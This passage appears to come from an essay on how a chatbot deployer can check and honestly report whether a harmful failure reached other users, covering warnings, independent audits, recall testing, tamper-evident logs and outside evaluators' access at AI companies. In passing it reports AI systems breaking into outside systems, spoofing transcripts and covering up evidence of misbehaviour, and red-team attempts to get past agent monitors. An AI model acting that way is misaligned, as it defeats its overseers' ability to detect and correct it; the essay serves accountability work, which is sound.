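If the deployer presumed no harm until harm was shown, it would help the injured user, fix the fault and write to nobody else. If a journalist asked, it could truthfully say that it knew of one case, but not that no one else was affected. If 3% of answers contained the bad advice, the chance that none of the 200 users received it is about 0.2%. Even "we have found no evidence of other cases" would mislead people unless the deployer added that it had deleted the conversations and had nothing to search.

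Under affected until excluded, it would write to all 200, perhaps like this:

> Between 1 and 14 June, our chatbot gave at least one person dangerous advice about a medicine. You asked it about the same medicine during that time. We have deleted your conversation, so we can't check what it told you. If you stopped taking a medicine or changed the dose because of its answer, please speak to a doctor or pharmacist now. Please don't make any further changes before you do. You can log in to see which medicine this concerns.

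The message leaves out the medicine's name in case someone else reads it, and it doesn't claim that the user received the bad advice. For users with no working email address, the deployer could follow HIPAA and post a notice in the app for 90 days. The warning would have been more useful six months earlier, since some people will have stopped the medicine in June and already sorted it out with their doctor, but it may still matter a great deal to anyone who hasn't.

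The case is harder if the re-runs produce the bad advice in only 0.03% of answers. The chance that any of the 200 received it is then about 6%, and on the values assumed earlier, a warning would do more harm than good. A strict version of "affected until excluded" would still require the deployer to warn all 200. A version modelled on HIPAA would let the deployer skip the warning if it showed a low probability that anyone received the advice, which seems more sensible.

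However, by the rule of three, the deployer would need about 300 re-runs without any bad advice to put the rate below 1%, and the questions would have to resemble what users really typed. The injured user is also a reason to doubt the estimate, because if the rate were 0.03%, the chance of even one case among the 201 people who asked would have been only 6%. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since a chatbot that answers questions about thousands of medicines will have an unlucky case somewhere, but the deployer should check whether its test questions were too easy.

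A presumption that is right for warnings may be wrong for other purposes. If the deployer paid all 200 users, about 194 of them would get money for bad advice they never received, assuming the 3% rate. If it paid only those who could prove what the chatbot told them, most of the six who did receive the advice would get nothing, because the deployer deleted the proof. A public count of "201 people affected" would be as unfounded as "one person affected". With a 3% rate, the deployer could say that it has confirmed one case, that 200 other people may have received the same advice, and that its tests suggest about six of them did.

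## What an independent audit would need to check

The last of the five premises behind "no one else was affected" is that someone other than the deployer can check the other four. Suppose the deployer in the running example has searchable records for 90 million of its 100 million conversations, because users deleted the other 10 million. It plans to draw 1 million of the records at random and run its monitor over them. It should bring in an auditor before the search starts, because some of the checks are impossible afterward.

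### Before the search

The auditor first asks for a written definition of the failure, dated before the search, with rulings on borderline examples such as advice to skip one dose. Suppose the search then finds 12 conversations in which the chatbot told someone to halve a dose. All 12 count as failures if the definition covers any unsafe change to a prescription, but none do if it covers only advice to stop a prescribed medicine. A deployer that wrote the definition after seeing those conversations could choose which count to report. OpenAI similarly argues that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the evaluators set out to test.

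The auditor then asks for an inventory of every system that holds, or should hold, records of the chatbot's use, with daily totals for each. These totals have to match the servers' counts, which the auditor should get directly from the people who run the servers. Here the servers counted 100 million conversations and the logs hold 90 million. The deployer says users deleted the other 10 million, so the auditor asks for the record of deletions. If it lists only 9.2 million, the remaining 800,000 conversations are missing for some other reason.

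A deployer's inventory will omit any server the deployer forgot. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, all the non-public evidence came from Anthropic, in the form of existing company documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Interviews can still help because an engineer may mention a system that the documents leave out. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said of such interviews in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Asking for records can also help. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first scan had missed.

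The auditor also needs the exact query, the monitor's version and settings, and the prompt for any language model that reads the records. Evaluators seldom publish all of this. METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face included a methods appendix but omitted the prompts and code, as Cotra (2026), who worked on the report, acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor inside the company can see such details and should also ask for a list of every earlier run, including abandoned ones, because a deployer that tried five monitors could otherwise report only the one that found nothing.

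### Testing the search

To measure recall, the auditor writes artificial cases and hides them among the records that the deployer is about to search, without telling the staff who review the flags. If the search finds 28 of 30, the auditor can be 95% confident that its recall for cases like these is at least 80%. The artificial cases have to go into the sample being searched, because if the auditor scattered 30 among all 90 million records, a random sample of 1 million would contain none of them about 72% of the time.

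An outsider may also think of failures that the deployer hasn't considered. In reports from March and October 2026, METR describes two three-week attempts to get past the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

The auditor should also reread the flags that staff dismissed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A reviewer of deployment logs could dismiss a correct flag on medical advice in the same way.

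The auditor should draw the sample, because a deployer could keep discarding samples, without saying so, until one showed no harm. The deployer first gives the auditor a fixed, numbered list of the records, and the auditor then selects records by number. If the auditor generates the numbers from something neither side controls, such as the next national lottery draw, the deployer can check that the auditor didn't choose them by hand.

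People who haven't seen the monitor's scores should then read some of the conversations it didn't flag. With a failure this rare, they will learn very little about recall, but they may notice problems the definition omits, such as the chatbot telling users that a dangerous side effect is normal. Reading 3,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 100 hours, so the auditor should choose mostly conversations about medicines.

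### The arithmetic and the wording

After the search, the auditor recalculates the result from the raw counts. With 1 million records searched, no cases found and 80% recall, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.75 cases per million, or about 340 across the 90 million recorded conversations. This limit does not cover the 10 million conversations that users deleted.

This limit has 95% confidence only if recall really is at least 80%. The test with artificial cases had a 5% chance of overstating recall, so the two results together support only about 90% confidence. For 95% overall, the auditor can allow each result a 2.5% chance of error. The lower bound on recall then falls to about 78%, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.7, and the limit rises to about 430 conversations.

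Finally, the auditor compares the public statement with the result. METR did this in 2026 for a claim about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as plausible that the company had exceeded that figure. METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

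In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models at the time were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording matched the central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to the threshold, which nobody could have seen from the public report alone.

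In the running example, the auditor should object if the deployer claims that "no one else was affected". The auditor should also object if the deployer says "an independent audit found no other cases" without saying that the search covered only 1 million conversations.

### Making records hard to alter

An auditor who arrives months after a failure has to consider whether anyone has changed the records since. Hash functions make such changes easier to detect. They turn any text into a short code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

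In a hash chain, the deployer calculates each record's code from its text and the previous record's code. This is a chain of three chatbot answers, with invented codes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Text | Calculated from | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Take one tablet a day." | Text of record 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | "Stop taking the tablets." | Text of record 2 and 7c1e | b094 |
| 3 | "Drink plenty of water." | Text of record 3 and b094 | 2fd8 |

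If someone later changes record 2 to "Keep taking the tablets", the codes for records 2 and 3 change. Deleting record 2 also changes the code for record 3. An auditor who wrote down the original final code, 2fd8, would find that the chain now ends in a different one.

Someone who controls the whole log could alter it and recalculate every code, and the new chain would look consistent. An outsider therefore needs to hold one of the original codes. The deployer could send its latest code every night to an auditor or to a time-stamping service, which signs the code with the date and learns nothing about the conversations. The deployer could have its definition of the failure stamped in the same way, to prove that it wrote the definition before the search.

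A Merkle tree lets an auditor check a single record quickly. The deployer calculates a code for each record, then combines the codes in pairs, repeating this until only one code, the root, remains. With 90 million records, that takes 27 rounds. Suppose the auditor already holds the root and draws one record to check. The deployer has to supply that record and 27 codes from the tree, which the auditor uses to recalculate the root. If the deployer had substituted a harmless conversation, the result wouldn't match the root the auditor holds. The auditor can do this check without seeing the other 89,999,999 records.

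Users can still delete their conversations. The deployer erases the text and keeps the code, so the tree still works and the auditor can count the deletions. (Someone could guess a very short message by trying likely texts until a code matched. To prevent this, the deployer adds a random number to each record before calculating the code, and erases that number along with the text.)

These methods show that stored records haven't changed since the outsider received the code, but not that the deployer stored everything. One of OpenAI's services stopped writing audit events in late 2025. A hash chain would have linked the remaining events without showing a gap, so the auditor still needs the separate counts.

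A hash chain also preserves a false record just as well as a true one. METR's staff spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as other security-critical systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

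### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to outside assessments that mostly concern how models behave in tests, in training and in the companies' own use. These aren't audits of what happened to users, but their terms suggest what an auditor studying those outcomes could obtain.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

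METR's list of updates contained no report on the four incidents as of 23 November. But the list also omits METR's August report on Hugging Face, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that METR hasn't published one.

With this access, METR could check the claim that Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or worse severity. It could ask which environments the scan covered, draw its own sample, and read transcripts that neither stage of the scan had flagged. It would also need to plant known cases to measure the scan's recall. An outside check seems particularly useful because, before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run.

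On 15 October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that gives a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

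These terms probably permit nearly every step of the audit for records of tests and training, but customers' conversations would be harder to audit. By default, Anthropic's own employees can't read retained conversations with its most capable models, so a METR researcher with an employee's access presumably can't either.

Redaction can also remove much of the evidence behind an audit's conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is much broader than the one in the October terms, which Anthropic announced after the work began in August. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose this and list important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know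 how much they have to take on trust.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Also in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four agreements are more limited than what Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of those two agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR.

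| Arrangement | Access | What the company can redact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow categories set in advance | No veto, and METR can comment on redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, which can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
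| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Confidential information | Independent, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

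One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use." Subversion here means a model undermining the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's list of what Apollo can access in the first stage includes behaviour its monitors have flagged. To test the claim properly, Apollo would also need a random sample of what the monitors didn't flag, and an inventory of the places where a model could have acted.

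METR's agreement allows it to draw a random sample and read it afresh, because METR can set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, but only within one training run. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, which is similar to testing a monitor's recall. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is further from an audit.

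Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with an employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In an audit of logs, a restriction like this would most weaken the inventory, because an engineer who remembers a server without logging may not be on the list.

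Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, though the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier promise. If OpenAI is right, a company can keep its pledge without letting an outsider check any claim about its users.

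### Objections to an audit

An audit takes skilled people a long time. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An audit of one search for one failure should need much less, but a small company still couldn't afford one for every complaint. Instead, it can say that it knows of one case and hasn't searched for others, which requires no audit.

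Users may also object to an outsider reading what they told a chatbot about their health. Most of the steps don't require this. The auditor can check the definition, the counts, the query and the arithmetic without opening a conversation, and the artificial cases don't come from real users. A sealed search can count matches without showing anyone the text. The fresh reading does require real conversations. The auditor could limit it to users who consent, though they may not be typical.

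Companies also worry about trade secrets. Reuters found that this worry had led both Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what outside evaluators can publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The worry is reasonable for training methods, and publishing a monitor's exact settings could help people evade the monitor. But a reader who wants to judge a claim that harm was absent mainly needs the coverage, recall, sampling fraction and detection limit. Publishing those numbers might embarrass the deployer, but it wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

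The hardest objection to answer is that the deployer chooses the auditor and often pays it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, apart from free use of the models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Both still depend on the companies for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its examiners.

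Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra also thinks AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify. Claims about a search of logs are easier to make precise. If one auditor reports that the search found 28 of 30 artificial cases, a second auditor can write 30 more and check whether the search finds a similar share.

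### A statement the deployer could publish

If the search of 1 million records finds no other cases and the audit confirms the figures, an honest deployer could publish something like this:

> Our chatbot told a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the user ended up in hospital, so we searched for other conversations in which it gave similar advice. The chatbot held 100 million conversations in the period we checked. We have records of 90 million, a coverage of 90%. Users deleted the other 10 million, and we can't tell what the chatbot said in those. An outside auditor picked 1 million of the records at random, a sampling fraction of about 1.1%, and we found no other cases in them. The auditor also hid 30 artificial cases in this sample, and we found 28. This suggests a recall of at least 80% for cases like those, but we may miss advice with very different wording. Our detection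 limit is 3.75 per million. If about 340 or more of the 90 million recorded conversations contained this advice, and our recall is at least 80%, we had at least a 95% chance of finding one. We could easily have missed a smaller number, so we can't say that no one else was affected. We searched for the advice, not for injuries, and we don't know what people did after reading it. We ask anyone who stopped or changed a medicine because of something our chatbot told them to speak to a doctor or pharmacist now, before making any further changes.
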